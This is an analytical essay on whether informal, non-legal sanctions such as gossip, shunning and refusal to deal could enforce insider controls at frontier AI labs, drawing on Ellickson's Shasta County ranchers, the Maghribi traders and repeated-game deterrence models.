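# The conditions for order without law, and whether frontier AI labs meet them

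## What order without law is, and what would need enforcing at an AI lab

Order without law is compliance with rules that rests mainly on sanctions other than the state's, such as gossip, a refusal to trade, or expulsion from a club. The phrase is the title of a 1991 book by the Yale law professor Robert Ellickson about neighbours in rural California who dealt with stray cattle by their own norms and mostly ignored the law. Economists and legal historians have found similar arrangements among merchants, some of whom ran their own tribunals. At frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, someone has to stop insiders from turning those models to their own ends, and it is unclear how much courts and regulators could do to prevent this.

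Ellickson's *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist* discusses a case from the 2014 football World Cup, in which the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit the shoulder of an Italian defender, Giorgio Chiellini. None of the four match officials saw the bite, so the referee gave Italy only a free kick. Brazil's prosecutors could perhaps have charged Suárez, and Chiellini could perhaps have sued him, but neither did. Two days later the disciplinary committee of FIFA, the private association that runs the tournament, banned Suárez from its matches for four months and from Uruguay's next nine games, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. He appealed inside FIFA and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private arbitral body, and lost both times. The whole process took less than two months, and no state court heard any part of it.

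In order without law, shunning, disdain or violence replaces the court's power to compel. Richman (2012), in *Norms and Law*, complains that scholars had confused this with bargaining in the shadow of the law, in which parties settle privately on terms that roughly match what they know a judge would award. Ordinary commercial arbitration belongs in the second category, because a state court will enforce the arbitrator's decision. The Suárez case has features of both. FIFA's contracts oblige players to accept arbitration, and a Swiss court can review the result, but FIFA needed no court to enforce the ban because it decides who plays in its matches.

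Some trades go further and run private legal systems, in which they write their own rules, appoint their own members as arbitrators and expel anyone who defies a ruling. Richman thinks trades build these systems because private punishment enforces promises that courts would enforce badly or at greater cost. The usual explanation is that private hearings are cheaper and more expert than public ones. If Richman is right, a code of conduct signed by every AI lab would count for little unless the signatories could punish whoever broke it.

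### Five sources of control

Ellickson identifies five sources of control that might have restrained Suárez. The list is useful because it separates what people tend to lump together as "culture" or "self-regulation".

*Personal ethics* come first. Most people have absorbed a norm against biting and would feel guilty if they broke it. *Norms in Law and Economics* (McAdams and Rasmusen, 2005) treats guilt as a penalty that a person suffers even when nobody else finds out, whereas a person can avoid losing other people's esteem by misbehaving in secret.

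Next is *the injured party's self-help*. Chiellini could have bitten Suárez back, or Suárez's later opponents could have roughed him up on the victims' behalf, though Ellickson found no sign that anyone did so in the following two years.

*Group norms* work through third parties, who gossip about the offender or avoid him. In an earlier article, *The Origin, Development, and Regulation of Norms*, McAdams describes norms as informal regularities that people feel obliged to follow because of an internal sense of duty, fear of nonlegal sanctions, or both.

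FIFA applied *organisations' rules*, with a written code and a committee to enforce it. The last source is *the state*, with its police and courts. Ellickson thinks lawyers habitually overrate it.

More than one of the five could usually act, so a society also needs some understanding about which of them should. Football fans broadly agreed that FIFA should deal with the bite. Ellickson predicts, by contrast, that the American Law and Economics Association would refuse to investigate one member's charge of plagiarism against another, because academic gossip already punishes plagiarists severely and the association would do the job worse. His general hypothesis is that a private association tends to police its members where it is comparatively good at it. He qualifies this heavily. Free-riding can stop a useful association from forming, and an association that suits its members may harm everyone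 else. Still, the same sort of question is the right one for AI labs, and answering it requires comparing the labs and their staff with the other bodies that might do the policing. Showing that they would do it imperfectly is not enough.

### Insider controls and who could break them

A frontier lab's most valuable asset is probably its model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Insider controls are the rules and checks that stop a lab's staff or leaders from misusing its models, weights or computing power. For example, a lab might require two people to approve any copy of the weights before it leaves the secure servers. It might log what every employee, including the chief executive, asks an internal model to do, and send the log to a reviewer outside that employee's chain of command. It might also forbid anyone to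 secretly train a model to favour a particular person, and have a separate team look for signs of such training.

A single engineer could break such a rule by copying the weights for a buyer. A small group could break one by using the company's most capable model, with its safeguards off, to hack into other people's computers. The leadership could also break one, and this case differs in kind because a chief executive doesn't need to steal anything. He can order staff to stop the logging, choose the reviewers, and give a respectable reason for both. The table compares how Ellickson's five sources of control apply to an engineer and to a chief executive.

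| Source of control | Against an engineer who copies the weights | Against a chief executive who misuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ethics | The engineer's own guilt | The executive's own guilt |
| The injured party's self-help | Managers cut off access and demand the copy back | The company is one victim, and the executive runs it; outside victims may not know |
| Group norms | Colleagues shun the engineer; other labs refuse to hire him | Staff refuse orders, resign or talk; rival labs end joint work |
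| Organisations' rules | The security team investigates and the company dismisses him | The board can dismiss the executive, if it finds out |
| The state | Prosecutors charge him with theft | Prosecutors or regulators act, if some law covers the conduct |

Every row lists some enforcement against the engineer, and there the company's interest aligns with the public's. The right-hand column has much less in it. The organisation's own enforcement is weakest when the offender controls the organisation. Ellickson's account of associations helps explain why FIFA is a poor guide here. He is interested in bodies whose members help govern them, whereas a company is a hierarchy. He notes that companies do control their employees, often through codes of ethics, but a code imposed from above does little to constrain the person at the top.

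That leaves much of the enforcement to group norms, which might operate among rival labs or among lab staff. Rival labs could police one another by refusing to hire a known offender, no longer sharing security findings with a lab whose leaders had abused their access, or publishing what they knew. Lab staff could police their colleagues and bosses by refusing to carry out an order, leaving, or telling someone. The two groups see different things and have different punishments available, and one might meet the conditions for order without law while the other fails them.

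### When a member complies

The standard way to state those conditions is with a repeated game. McAdams and Rasmusen use the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves eight. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve eight years instead of one.

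Suppose the same two people face this choice repeatedly, with no known last round. Each stays silent until the other confesses, then confesses in every later round, a policy game theorists call grim trigger. A suspect who confesses first serves one year less in that round, but in each later round he serves eight years instead of one, a loss of seven. Whether confessing first benefits him depends on how much he cares about later rounds.

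The same reasoning covers any group and any rule. Four quantities matter.

- G is the one-time gain from defecting, that is, from breaking the rule while others keep it.
- p is the chance that the others notice.
- L is what the defector loses in each period once the group has begun to punish him.
- δ (delta) is the weight he puts on the next period relative to this one, a number between 0 and 1.

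A loss of L next period counts as δL today, the same loss a period later counts as δ²L, and so on. If the punishment starts next period and never ends, the total is L × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which sums to L × δ/(1 − δ). The defector suffers this only if the others notice, so he multiplies it by p. He complies when

G ≤ p × L × δ/(1 − δ).

For the two suspects, G is 1, L is 7 and p is 1, so the condition holds whenever δ is at least one eighth, and even quite impatient people would keep quiet. The inequality is a mild extension of a textbook result. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) scales the payoffs so that a lone defector gets 1, mutual defection yields 0 and mutual cooperation yields some r in between. Grim trigger then sustains cooperation when r + δ − 1 ≥ 0. Substituting G = 1 − r, L = r and p = 1 into the inequality above gives the same condition.

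*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) treats δ as the probability that the dealings continue for another round, and sets it at 0.75 for laboratory experiments. This second reading makes the arithmetic easier, because δ/(1 − δ) is then the average number of rounds still to come, which is three when δ is 0.75, nine at 0.9 and one at 0.5. So the most a group can deter is the chance of noticing, times the loss per round, times the average number of rounds still to come.

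Suppose a group can reduce a member's payoff by 10 per period for breaking a rule. If δ is 0.9 and the others always notice violations, the group can deter a member who would gain up to 90 by breaking the rule. If they notice only three violations in ten, the limit falls to 27. If they always notice but δ is 0.5, perhaps because members come and go, the limit is 10. A member who could gain 50 would therefore be deterred only in the first case.

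These figures generously assume that punishment starts next period and is permanent. FIFA's ban on Suárez lasted four months. If the first group above punished for five periods and then forgave, it would deter gains only up to about 37, rather than 90. If punishment were permanent and the others were sure to find out, but five periods late, with the defector going on as before in the meantime, the limit would be about 53. For stolen weights, or a model with a hidden loyalty, slow discovery seems at least as likely as quick discovery. But a member who plans to cheat every period until caught faces the same threshold as one who cheats once, since each round offers the same gain against the same risk.

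The inequality also assumes that the group will punish offenders, but punishers have to give something up. A lab that refuses to hire a gifted engineer because of what he did elsewhere loses the benefit of his work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Sustaining Cooperation* models this problem with specialised enforcers, who need their own incentive to punish. When the enforcers are effective enough, the best arrangement is for them alone to punish an ordinary offender, and only once, while the community at least partly keeps the enforcers in line. This resembles a lab where a security team disciplines the engineers and the rest of the staff watch the security team, though ordinary staff may not be able to watch it closely enough.

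The formula leaves out conscience. If a member would feel guilty about breaking the rule, the amount of guilt goes on the right-hand side, outside the product, because guilt does not depend on p. A group that deters gains up to 27 by punishment deters gains up to 37 if its members would also feel guilt worth 10. This makes personal ethics unusually valuable where misconduct is hard to see. McAdams and Rasmusen caution that if the material benefit of a violation rises while the guilt stays constant, violations will become more common. Guilt might well grow with the harm done, but nobody has measured how much guilt people feel when the benefit is control of a very powerful AI system.

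### The four conditions

Each term in the inequality corresponds to one of the conditions that writers on private order keep finding in the groups where it works.

Closeness mostly determines L. Suppose a member deals with ten others, and each relationship is worth 1 per period to him. If only the person he cheated drops him, L is 1, and with δ at 0.9 and certain detection the group deters gains up to 9. If all ten drop him, L is 10 and the limit is 90. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proves that self-interested people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation in this way, because cheating one of them brings sanctions from the others. He also gives an example, though not a general rule, in which this works when each person knows only what has happened to him. In most groups closeness raises p as well, because people who deal with each other often also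 talk. The ranchers whom Ellickson (1986) interviewed for *Of Coase and Cattle* shared water supplies, fences and a volunteer fire department, so a rancher who behaved badly over cattle had much else to lose.

The value of δ depends on whether the parties expect to deal with each other again. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean expected to need overseas agents year after year, so their δ was high, while an engineer who plans to retire next month has a low one. Cooperation is harder still when everyone knows which round is the last. McAdams and Rasmusen explain that nobody has a reason to cooperate in a known final round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. They also report that cooperation lasts until near the end if there is a small chance that the other player is emotional and will cooperate until betrayed.

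*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers the model that applies most directly to rival labs. It responds to a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, to slow AI development while safety research catches up, and examines when profit-maximising firms would hold to a safe pace without a government to make them. A lower discount rate (a higher δ), a greater hazard and faster progress in safety all favour restraint. The firms race when the hazard is low, and racing remains a possible outcome even when safety progresses at close to the maximum speed of development. These results support the general point about δ, but they concern only the pace of development. A lab could keep to an agreed pace while its chief executive misused its existing AI systems, so applying the results to misuse would need further argument.

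How observable defection is determines p, the chance that cheating is detected. A cotton merchant can open a bale and see whether the seller cheated him, but much of what happens inside a lab can't be checked that way. Bounded stakes limit G, the gain from cheating. A diamond dealer who disappears with a parcel of stones gains the price of the stones, and the trade can hope to outweigh that gain by shutting him out for life.

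The conditions are matters of degree, and because the terms multiply, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The group that notices three breaches in ten can again deter gains of up to 90 by raising the loss per period from 10 to a little over 33. The group with δ at 0.5 can do the same with a loss of 90 per period. A group that notices only one breach in a hundred, with L at 10 and δ at 0.9, deters gains only up to 0.9, and would have to raise L to 1,000 to deter gains of 90. A group cannot take from a member more than membership is worth to him, and p cannot exceed 1, but G has no comparable limit.

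Insider controls change these terms, which is a large part of the case for having them. A log raises p. A two-person rule lowers G for a lone engineer, who now has to find an accomplice and share the proceeds, and who may be exposed when he approaches one. Neither control changes the terms much for a chief executive who appoints both approvers and can read the log before anyone else, unless the approvers have something to fear from their colleagues if they go along with him.

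## Close-knit groups, from Shasta County ranchers to AI labs

How much people have to fear from their colleagues or neighbours depends largely on how close-knit the group is. Ellickson did his fieldwork in Shasta County, at the northern end of California's Central Valley, to test an economist's parable.

The parable came from Ronald Coase, who in 1960 imagined a rancher whose cattle strayed onto a farmer's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two men would end up with the same herd and the same fences whether or not the law made the rancher pay, because they would agree on whatever made the best use of the land. Shasta County was a good place to test this because its elected Board of Supervisors could change the rule. Most of the county was open range, where a rancher owed nothing if his cattle accidentally wandered onto unfenced land. The Board could "close" the range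 in any area, which made ranchers there liable for the damage their cattle did, however careful they had been. In 1973 it closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain, and in 1982 it refused to close 96 square miles next door, around Oak Run.

Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: eleven cattle ranchers, four farmers and thirteen owners of "ranchettes", small plots bought by retirees and migrants from the cities. The rest were with judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters, county officials and others whose work involved stray cattle. He checked their stories against court files and aerial photographs. He warned that he had sought people out instead of sampling them at random, and had probably talked to too many cooperative ones. That bias favors his main finding, that people cooperate, though the court files don't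 depend on anyone's willingness to talk.

### How the ranchers kept order

Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew whether they lived in open or closed range, but they knew much less about what the difference meant. Most believed that a rancher in open range never had to pay for damage his cattle did on someone else's land. In fact he did if he had driven them there on purpose, or if they had broken through a fence that met the statutory standard. In some respects the lawyers and insurance adjusters did worse than the ranchers. They applied ordinary negligence rules, and one adjuster thought the whole county was closed range.

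These mistakes made little difference to how neighbours dealt with stray cattle, because they followed their own rule that an owner was responsible for his animals, in open and closed range alike. Coase had rightly predicted that a change in the law would leave the fences between ranches and farms as they were, but Ellickson thought he had the explanation backwards. Instead of bargaining around the legal rule, neighbours ignored it, because learning and enforcing it was more trouble than dealing with each other directly.

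They applied their own rule with a good deal of tolerance. A landowner who found a stray telephoned its owner, who was expected to apologise, thank him and collect the animal. If collecting it was inconvenient, the stray might stay for months, eating perhaps $10 to $100 worth of feed, and the landowner almost never sent a bill. Deer and elk did as much damage anyway. When a rancher abused this tolerance, his neighbours responded with a series of measures, in a fairly settled order.

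Ranchers who suffered a loss began by remembering it and doing nothing about it. They dealt with their neighbours over many things, so each kept a rough mental account of who owed whom, and a favour over water could offset a debt over trampled grass. Larry Brennan lost six or seven tons of hay, which he valued at $300 to $500, to loose cattle belonging to a rancher, Frank Ellis. (The names of private people in the study are pseudonyms.) Ellis offered him hay, but Brennan refused it, partly because he blamed himself for stacking the bales in an unfenced spot and partly because he expected to have more influence over Ellis if Ellis owed him. Neighbours who did settle up preferred to do it in kind. If your goat ate someone's tomatoes, you helped to replant them, because handing over money would have seemed too cold.

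If the account stayed out of balance, the victim gossiped. One man told Ellickson he had deliberately spread word of a rancher's rudeness and got an apology. Gossip worked best on families who had been in the county for generations and meant to stay.

Threats came next. Six landowners volunteered, without embarrassment, that they had threatened to kill a trespassing animal if it came back. Two admitted to having herded strays to places where the owner would have great trouble fetching them. Killing a neighbour's cattle is a crime in California, but Ellickson learned of two people who had shot strays. One rancher described castrating a troublesome bull after a law enforcement official said that he "would have deaf ears". Ranchers who let their herds roam said that they worried about such retaliation, so a few violent acts probably had a large deterrent effect.

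Hardly anyone made a claim for money. In most years nobody in the county sued over trespassing livestock. An adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not recall one claim by a rancher for trespass damage in twenty years. Ranchette owners were more willing to involve outsiders. They called the county's animal control officer or their elected supervisor, and occasionally claimed on a rancher's insurance.

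Neighbours also shared the cost of fences this way, according to an anonymous review of the 1991 book on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Two ranchers who shared a boundary split materials and labour roughly in proportion to how many cattle each kept near it, and nobody asked a crop farmer to pay for keeping other people's animals out. Fencing cost thousands of dollars a mile. State law gave some landowners a right to make a neighbour contribute, but most did not know of it and, in the reviewer's judgment, would have ignored it if they had.

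The system had little effect on Ellis. He arrived in about 1973, and by 1981 he was running two or three thousand cattle loose in country where almost every other rancher fenced his herd. His neighbours gossiped about him and complained to the directors of the Cattlemen's Association, thinking a big rancher would care what other big ranchers thought, but he did not care about either. Residents stole his animals. A ranchette owner, Doug Heinz, seized three of the cattle and later sued for $750. Ellis countersued for $11,500, and his insurer eventually paid Heinz $400. Ellis did respond when a county supervisor, John Caton, threatened to support closing the range unless he built three miles of fence along a dangerous road. He built it for perhaps $10,000. Then beef prices fell, the banks seized his cattle, and he left the county in May 1982, ordering his men to tear the fence down on the way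 out.

The president of the Cattlemen's Association had told the Board that informal pressure would not work on Ellis because he had not been in the county very long. In the inequality, L was close to zero for him because he was getting little from his neighbours that they could take away.

Motorists had even less to do with the ranchers. When a car hit a cow on the highway, the driver was usually a stranger with no past favours to weigh against the damage, which could be large, so insurers and courts did get involved. Ranchers believed that in open range "the motorist buys the cow". Astral Codex Ten calls this wrong, since the designation of the range had almost no effect on who paid for a collision, and ranchers who got as far as court either settled or lost. One couple without enough insurance lost $100,000 after a driver hit three of their cattle in open range. The law still affected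 what ranchers did, because they misunderstood it. After a closure, those who ran their cattle loose gave up grazing leases in the area.

### What makes a group close-knit

In the book, Ellickson calls a group close-knit when "informal power is broadly distributed among group members" and the information they need for informal control circulates easily among them. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, he counts the rural residents of Shasta County as close-knit, the people of a small remote island as more so, and the patrons of an airport singles bar as not close-knit at all. Group size matters only indirectly, because gossip works better and retaliation is easier in a small population. The reviewer wishes the book had said how many people it was describing, and guesses 300 to 1,000 in perhaps 100 to 300 families.

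The definition supports the hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop norms that maximise their total welfare in their everyday dealings with one another. The hypothesis describes what groups do without recommending it. It assumes ground rules against murder, theft and the like, leaves out charity, and counts only the welfare of members, not of outsiders they harm.

For example, making owners responsible for damage by stray cattle regardless of fault saves neighbours from investigating who was careless, and because they settle by adjusting their mental accounts, the extra sanctions take almost no effort. The rule also places the burden on ranchers, who can prevent the damage more cheaply than their victims can. Ellickson predicts that in the mid-nineteenth century, when barbed wire did not exist and crop fields were rare, the farmer would have had to fence the cattle out. This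 prediction is sensible, and it is needed because Ellickson formed the theory after he had seen Shasta County, so the county can't be much of a test of it.

In Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, David Friedman complains that the book never explains how efficient norms arise. He guesses that small groups adopt a useful norm among themselves, benefit from it, and grow or attract imitators. If he is right, a norm will spread only if it helps the first few people who follow it. Nineteenth-century whalers had good norms for deciding who owned a whale that one ship had harpooned and another had brought in, and any two captains could profit from agreeing on one. They had no norm limiting the number of whales killed, because a limit helps only if everybody keeps it, so they hunted one species after another almost to extinction.

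Yngvesson, in *Beastly Neighbors*, disputes that the group was close-knit. As an anthropologist, she sees a hierarchy. Ranching families had been there for generations, knew the officials, and united against any proposal to increase their liability. Ranchette owners were newcomers with few allies. She asks who belonged to the group, since Ellickson's book at times seems to include passing motorists. She also objects to treating Ellis and Heinz as deviants, because quarrels like theirs were how residents worked out their standing in the county. And she suspects that some victims put up with losses because they had no better option, since courts tend to regard such disputes as a nuisance and a poor ranchette owner could not afford a lawyer over a few hundred dollars.

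This last suggestion explains only part of the pattern. Yngvesson herself mentions Bob Moquet, a rancher who took numerous motorists to small claims court over dead cattle. A yearling sold for about $375 at auction in 1982, so a claim of that size was evidently worth filing, yet Brennan chose not to bring a claim of about that size against Ellis. Yngvesson's main point still stands. At least eight ranchette owners built fences at their own expense just to keep Ellis's cattle out. A live-and-let-live norm evens out when both sides own cattle, but someone with two horses on a small plot will never do as much damage as he suffers. Ellickson acknowledged this and thought that mental accounts and self-help would correct the imbalance. The ranchette owners turned to officials and petitions, which suggests that these remedies often failed.

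Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, argues that Ellickson's study treats law as what lawyers know and so overlooks the law of ownership, which had already settled who held which land and divided old owners from new. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, faults both Coase and Ellickson for relying on models of rational economic man.

Allowing for these criticisms, the evidence for order without law is strong among the ranchers, who were roughly equal and had many dealings with one another. It is weaker between ranchers and their poorer neighbours, and does not hold up for relations with strangers. The two groups at the AI labs can be compared with each of these three relationships.

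### The rival labs

By most counts, only five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A few Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not far behind. The labs' leaders know one another, and many of them have worked together. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Elon Musk cofounded OpenAI before founding xAI in 2023.

AI labs also deal with each other in several ways, much as ranchers do. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The labs also hire one another's staff, lobby the same legislators and face attacks from the same hackers.

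The labs' closest equivalent to a Cattlemen's Association is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on the safety of advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This is at least the start of the circulation of news that Ellickson's definition of a close-knit group requires.

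The Forum's members are arguably close-knit. They are few, they have much to lose from one another's ill will, and they have a channel for warnings. A lab that learned that a rival's chief executive had used an internal model against outsiders could tell the others the same day.

The argument that frontier labs are not a close-knit group starts with the developers left out. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was among the six companies that had joined the Frontier Model Forum by 2024. Musk sued OpenAI that year, accusing its leaders of betraying its founding purpose, and OpenAI countersued in 2025. That September, xAI brought a separate suit alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI engineers to get its trade secrets. In Shasta County, people saw a lawsuit as a sign that someone was not a good neighbour. Yngvesson would see it instead as one way rivals fight over the terms on which they'll live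 together. That may be partly true of companies, which sue each other more readily than ranchers do and often go on trading. But a lab would have good reason to spread rumours of misconduct at a company it was suing, true or not. Third parties would then have good reason to discount them, and gossip is a useful sanction only when people believe it.

Distance also weakens these conditions between American and Chinese labs. An American company probably learns little about who can reach the internal systems of DeepSeek or Alibaba, and it has few ordinary dealings with them that it could withdraw. Chinese labs have also released the weights of many of their strongest models, as DeepSeek did with R1 in January 2025, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it. Insider controls matter less for these models, because nobody needs to steal free weights and a chief executive gains no private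 advantage from a model that everyone has. The danger comes instead from models the developer has trained but not released, which are also the ones outsiders know least about.

The other part of the definition is power, in particular whether each member can hurt the others. One lab can hurt another in several ways.

A lab can cut off a rival's access to its models. Anthropic did this to OpenAI in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of terms that forbid customers to build competing products with them. It left access open for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and noted that its own models remained available to Anthropic. This was self-help by the injured party, more like a rancher driving a stray off his land than punishment by the community. The sanction was also mild, because a frontier lab has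 its own models and can do without a rival's more easily than other customers can. It would be much harsher on a small software company that had built its product on one model.

Labs that sell computing power, such as Google and Amazon, have a heavier sanction, since they could seriously harm a customer by withdrawing it. But customers mostly can't do the same to them, and a supplier that used this sanction would lose a large customer and perhaps part of its investment. Rivals have other sanctions, such as publishing what they know or refusing to hire an offender. They would lose less by using these, but such sanctions are weaker against a company than against a person.

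Suppose that each of five labs gains 1 per period from its dealings with each of the others. If all four rivals drop an offender, it loses 4 per period (L = 4), and with δ at 0.9 and certain detection they can deter gains from an offense of up to 36. If only the injured lab reacts, the limit is 9. Having so few labs makes it easier for them to agree on what happened, but if one or two don't take part, much of the punishment is lost. The rivals would also need to be sure that antitrust law allowed them to act together, since a joint refusal to deal can be an illegal boycott.

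The Forum itself adds little to L, because nobody needs its permission to train or sell a model, whereas FIFA controls who may play. A company the Forum expelled would lose some shared information and some standing with governments. Some people have proposed a self-regulatory body with statutory powers, which could take away much more.

Friedman's whaling example suggests which rules the labs might still manage to keep. Two labs gain from telling each other about a break-in even if a third keeps quiet, so a norm of sharing security findings could start small and spread. Mutual inspection of insider controls is a borderline case. Two labs that opened their access logs to each other would each gain some protection against a takeover from inside the other, but they would also expose secrets and remain unprotected against the third lab. The more the danger depends on the worst-controlled lab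 anywhere, the more a rule of mutual inspection resembles a limit on the whale catch.

Ellis may be the best example of how informal sanctions can fail. He was a large-scale rancher who did not care what his neighbours thought, and the sanctions that worked on old ranching families did not work on him. A lab whose leaders thought they were about to pull far ahead of the others would be in a similar position, and would have even less reason than Ellis to care about next year's joint projects.

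### The staff

Lab employees look more like the ranchers in some ways. Many of them live in or around San Francisco, with a smaller cluster in London. They studied under the same professors, go to the same conferences and parties, and have friends and former colleagues at rival firms, partly because people change employers so often. An engineer whose colleagues despise him may lose both his friends and his next job, as a rancher could lose both his good name and his help with the fence. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and interviews like Ellickson's in Shasta County would be very useful for finding out whom lab staff have shunned, and for what.

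Lab staff showed that they can act together across company lines in July 2026, when employees of several firms signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". People who sign a letter alongside a competitor's employees have talked to them, or at least trust the same organisers, and are willing to let their own managers see it. The letter is therefore decent evidence that news and opinion travel between firms, but poor evidence that the signatories would punish anyone. Signing a public appeal about an industry's policy is much safer than refusing a superior's order or reporting a friend to the security team, and it gets safer with each additional signature.

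OpenAI's employees showed their collective power in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman was back in less than a week. Hardly any group in Shasta County could have done as much so quickly. But the staff used their power to restore the leader and remove most of the people with the authority to dismiss him. They had reasons unrelated to shielding misconduct, including the board's failure to explain itself and the value of their own shares. Employees would probably have some of the same reasons to stand by a leader who had abused the company's models.

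In 2023, OpenAI had about as many employees as Astral Codex Ten guesses the ranching district had residents. The large labs now employ thousands of people, few of whom know each other. Insider controls concern a smaller group, the people who can copy weights, change a training run or read the logs. That group might be very close-knit, and a leader could easily choose its members.

Yngvesson's objection applies more strongly inside a lab than it did in Shasta County. Two engineers on the same team can do each other roughly equal harm by complaining, withholding help or warning friends elsewhere. An engineer and a chief executive have nothing like that equality, because the executive can dismiss the engineer, end his access to a project and decide much of his pay. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing equity they had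 already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Such an agreement directly restricts gossip. An engineer has no comparable power over his boss unless a few hundred colleagues act with him, and they must first hear of the misconduct from somebody who takes the risk alone.

The staff of an AI lab are plausibly close-knit among themselves but not with their leaders. If the criticisms of the Shasta County study are right, the ranchers were in roughly the same position, close-knit with each other but not with the ranchette owners. Ties among staff may be enough to restrain the engineer who copies weights for a buyer, if his colleagues notice. To restrain an executive, the staff would have to act as a bloc, and the one time OpenAI's staff did so, they were defending their chief executive.

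Closeness among colleagues could even weaken the controls. The ranchers' first norm was to overlook small trespasses, because everyone's cattle strayed sometimes and keeping track of every minor loss of grass was a waste of time. Engineers who depend on one another all day have the same reason to overlook a skipped review or a borrowed password. Where two people must approve any copying of the weights, a neighbourly engineer would approve a colleague's request without checking it closely, and expect the same in return.

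## Repeated dealing, from the Maghribi traders to mobile lab staff

Shasta County's ranchers could see their neighbours' cattle and expected to live beside the owners for decades, but the Maghribi traders of the eleventh century often relied on partners they might not meet for years. The hope of further work, from the merchant they were serving and from the other merchants he wrote to, seems to have kept many of those partners honest. Lab staff are in a comparable position, because an engineer who breaks the rules at one lab may well want a job at another.

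### Merchants and their distant agents

The Maghribis were Jewish merchants from the Muslim West, mainly North Africa and Sicily, who traded from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, who wanted to sell pepper in Palermo could sail there with it or send it to an agent there. Sending it saved him the cost and danger of the voyage. The agent unloaded the cargo, paid the customs and the bribes, stored the goods and decided when to sell, to whom and at what price. The merchant saw none of this. An agent could disappear with the goods, or sell at a good price, report a bad one and keep the difference. A merchant who expected to be cheated would not hire the agent, and both would lose a profitable trade.

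The economist Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) that the traders avoided this problem by forming what he called a coalition. Members hired one another as agents. If an agent cheated one member, none of the others would hire him until he had compensated the victim. A known cheat also lost protection when he traded as a merchant, because the other members would not shun an agent for cheating him.

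The evidence comes from hundreds of business letters found in the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. The case that scholars have argued over most is that of Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Abun wrote to a former associate, Hayyim, that he knew Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters, and complained that nobody had ever suffered such repudiation. In another letter he wrote that nobody in the region would go into business with him. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, concludes that uninvolved people punished him harshly. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif cites, adds that Abun cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his network.

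However, according to a footnote in Greif's article, Moshe Gil, who edited the letters, concluded that the money came from the estate of Hayyim's own father. If Gil is right, Hayyim was reacting as a victim's heir, and the evidence that outsiders joined in rests on what Abun said about everyone else.

In a second case, a Fustat trader accused Yahya ben Musa, a Tunisian agent, of holding back the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people became hostile and that those who owed him money conspired to keep it from him. His capital was spread among other traders, so they could punish him by not paying. He told his correspondent that he wanted only to clear his name.

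### The wage that keeps an agent honest

Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, put the argument into a model, which Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, restates in simpler notation. In each period a merchant can hire one agent at a wage W. An agent who cheats keeps α (alpha) instead of the wage, and the merchant gets nothing. An agent without work earns an outside income w. In any period there is a chance τ (tau) that a merchant and an agent part through no fault of either, for example because a trade route shifts. An agent who loses his place that way finds another with chance h per period, but one who has cheated is never hired again.

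The merchant needs to pay a wage at which the agent earns as much by being honest as by cheating. Suppose δ is 0.9, τ is 0.2, h is 0.5, w is 1 and α is 10.

- A cheat gets 10 now and 1 in every later period. The later income is worth 9 today, so cheating is worth 19.
- Honest employment must therefore be worth 19 too.
- The prospects of an honest agent who has just lost his place are worth U, where U = 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9U). This makes U about 18.2, so he loses little, because he soon finds another merchant.
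- The wage plus the discounted value of next period must come to 19. That is, W + 0.9 × (0.8 × 19 + 0.2 × 18.2) = 19, so W is about 2.05.

In general, the lowest wage that works is

W = [1 − δ(1 − τ) − δτH] × [α + δw/(1 − δ)] − δτPw,

where H = h/(1 − δ(1 − h)) and P = (1 − h)/(1 − δ(1 − h)).

In the example, the agent could take 10 by cheating but accepts a wage of 2.05 instead. Cheating would gain him 7.95, which equals the present value of the future income he would lose. That lost income is his reputation bond. The table shows how the wage changes when one number changes and the rest stay the same.

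| Change | Lowest wage that keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Outside income is 2 instead of 1 | 2.93 |
| Cheating brings 20 instead of 10 | 3.21 |
| Chance of forced separation is 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 2.19 |
| δ is 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 3.04 |
| An honest agent's chance of new work is 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 2.67 |
| A cheat's chance of new work is 0.1 instead of 0 | 2.99 |
| A cheat's chance of new work is 0.5, the same as an honest agent's | 6.76 |

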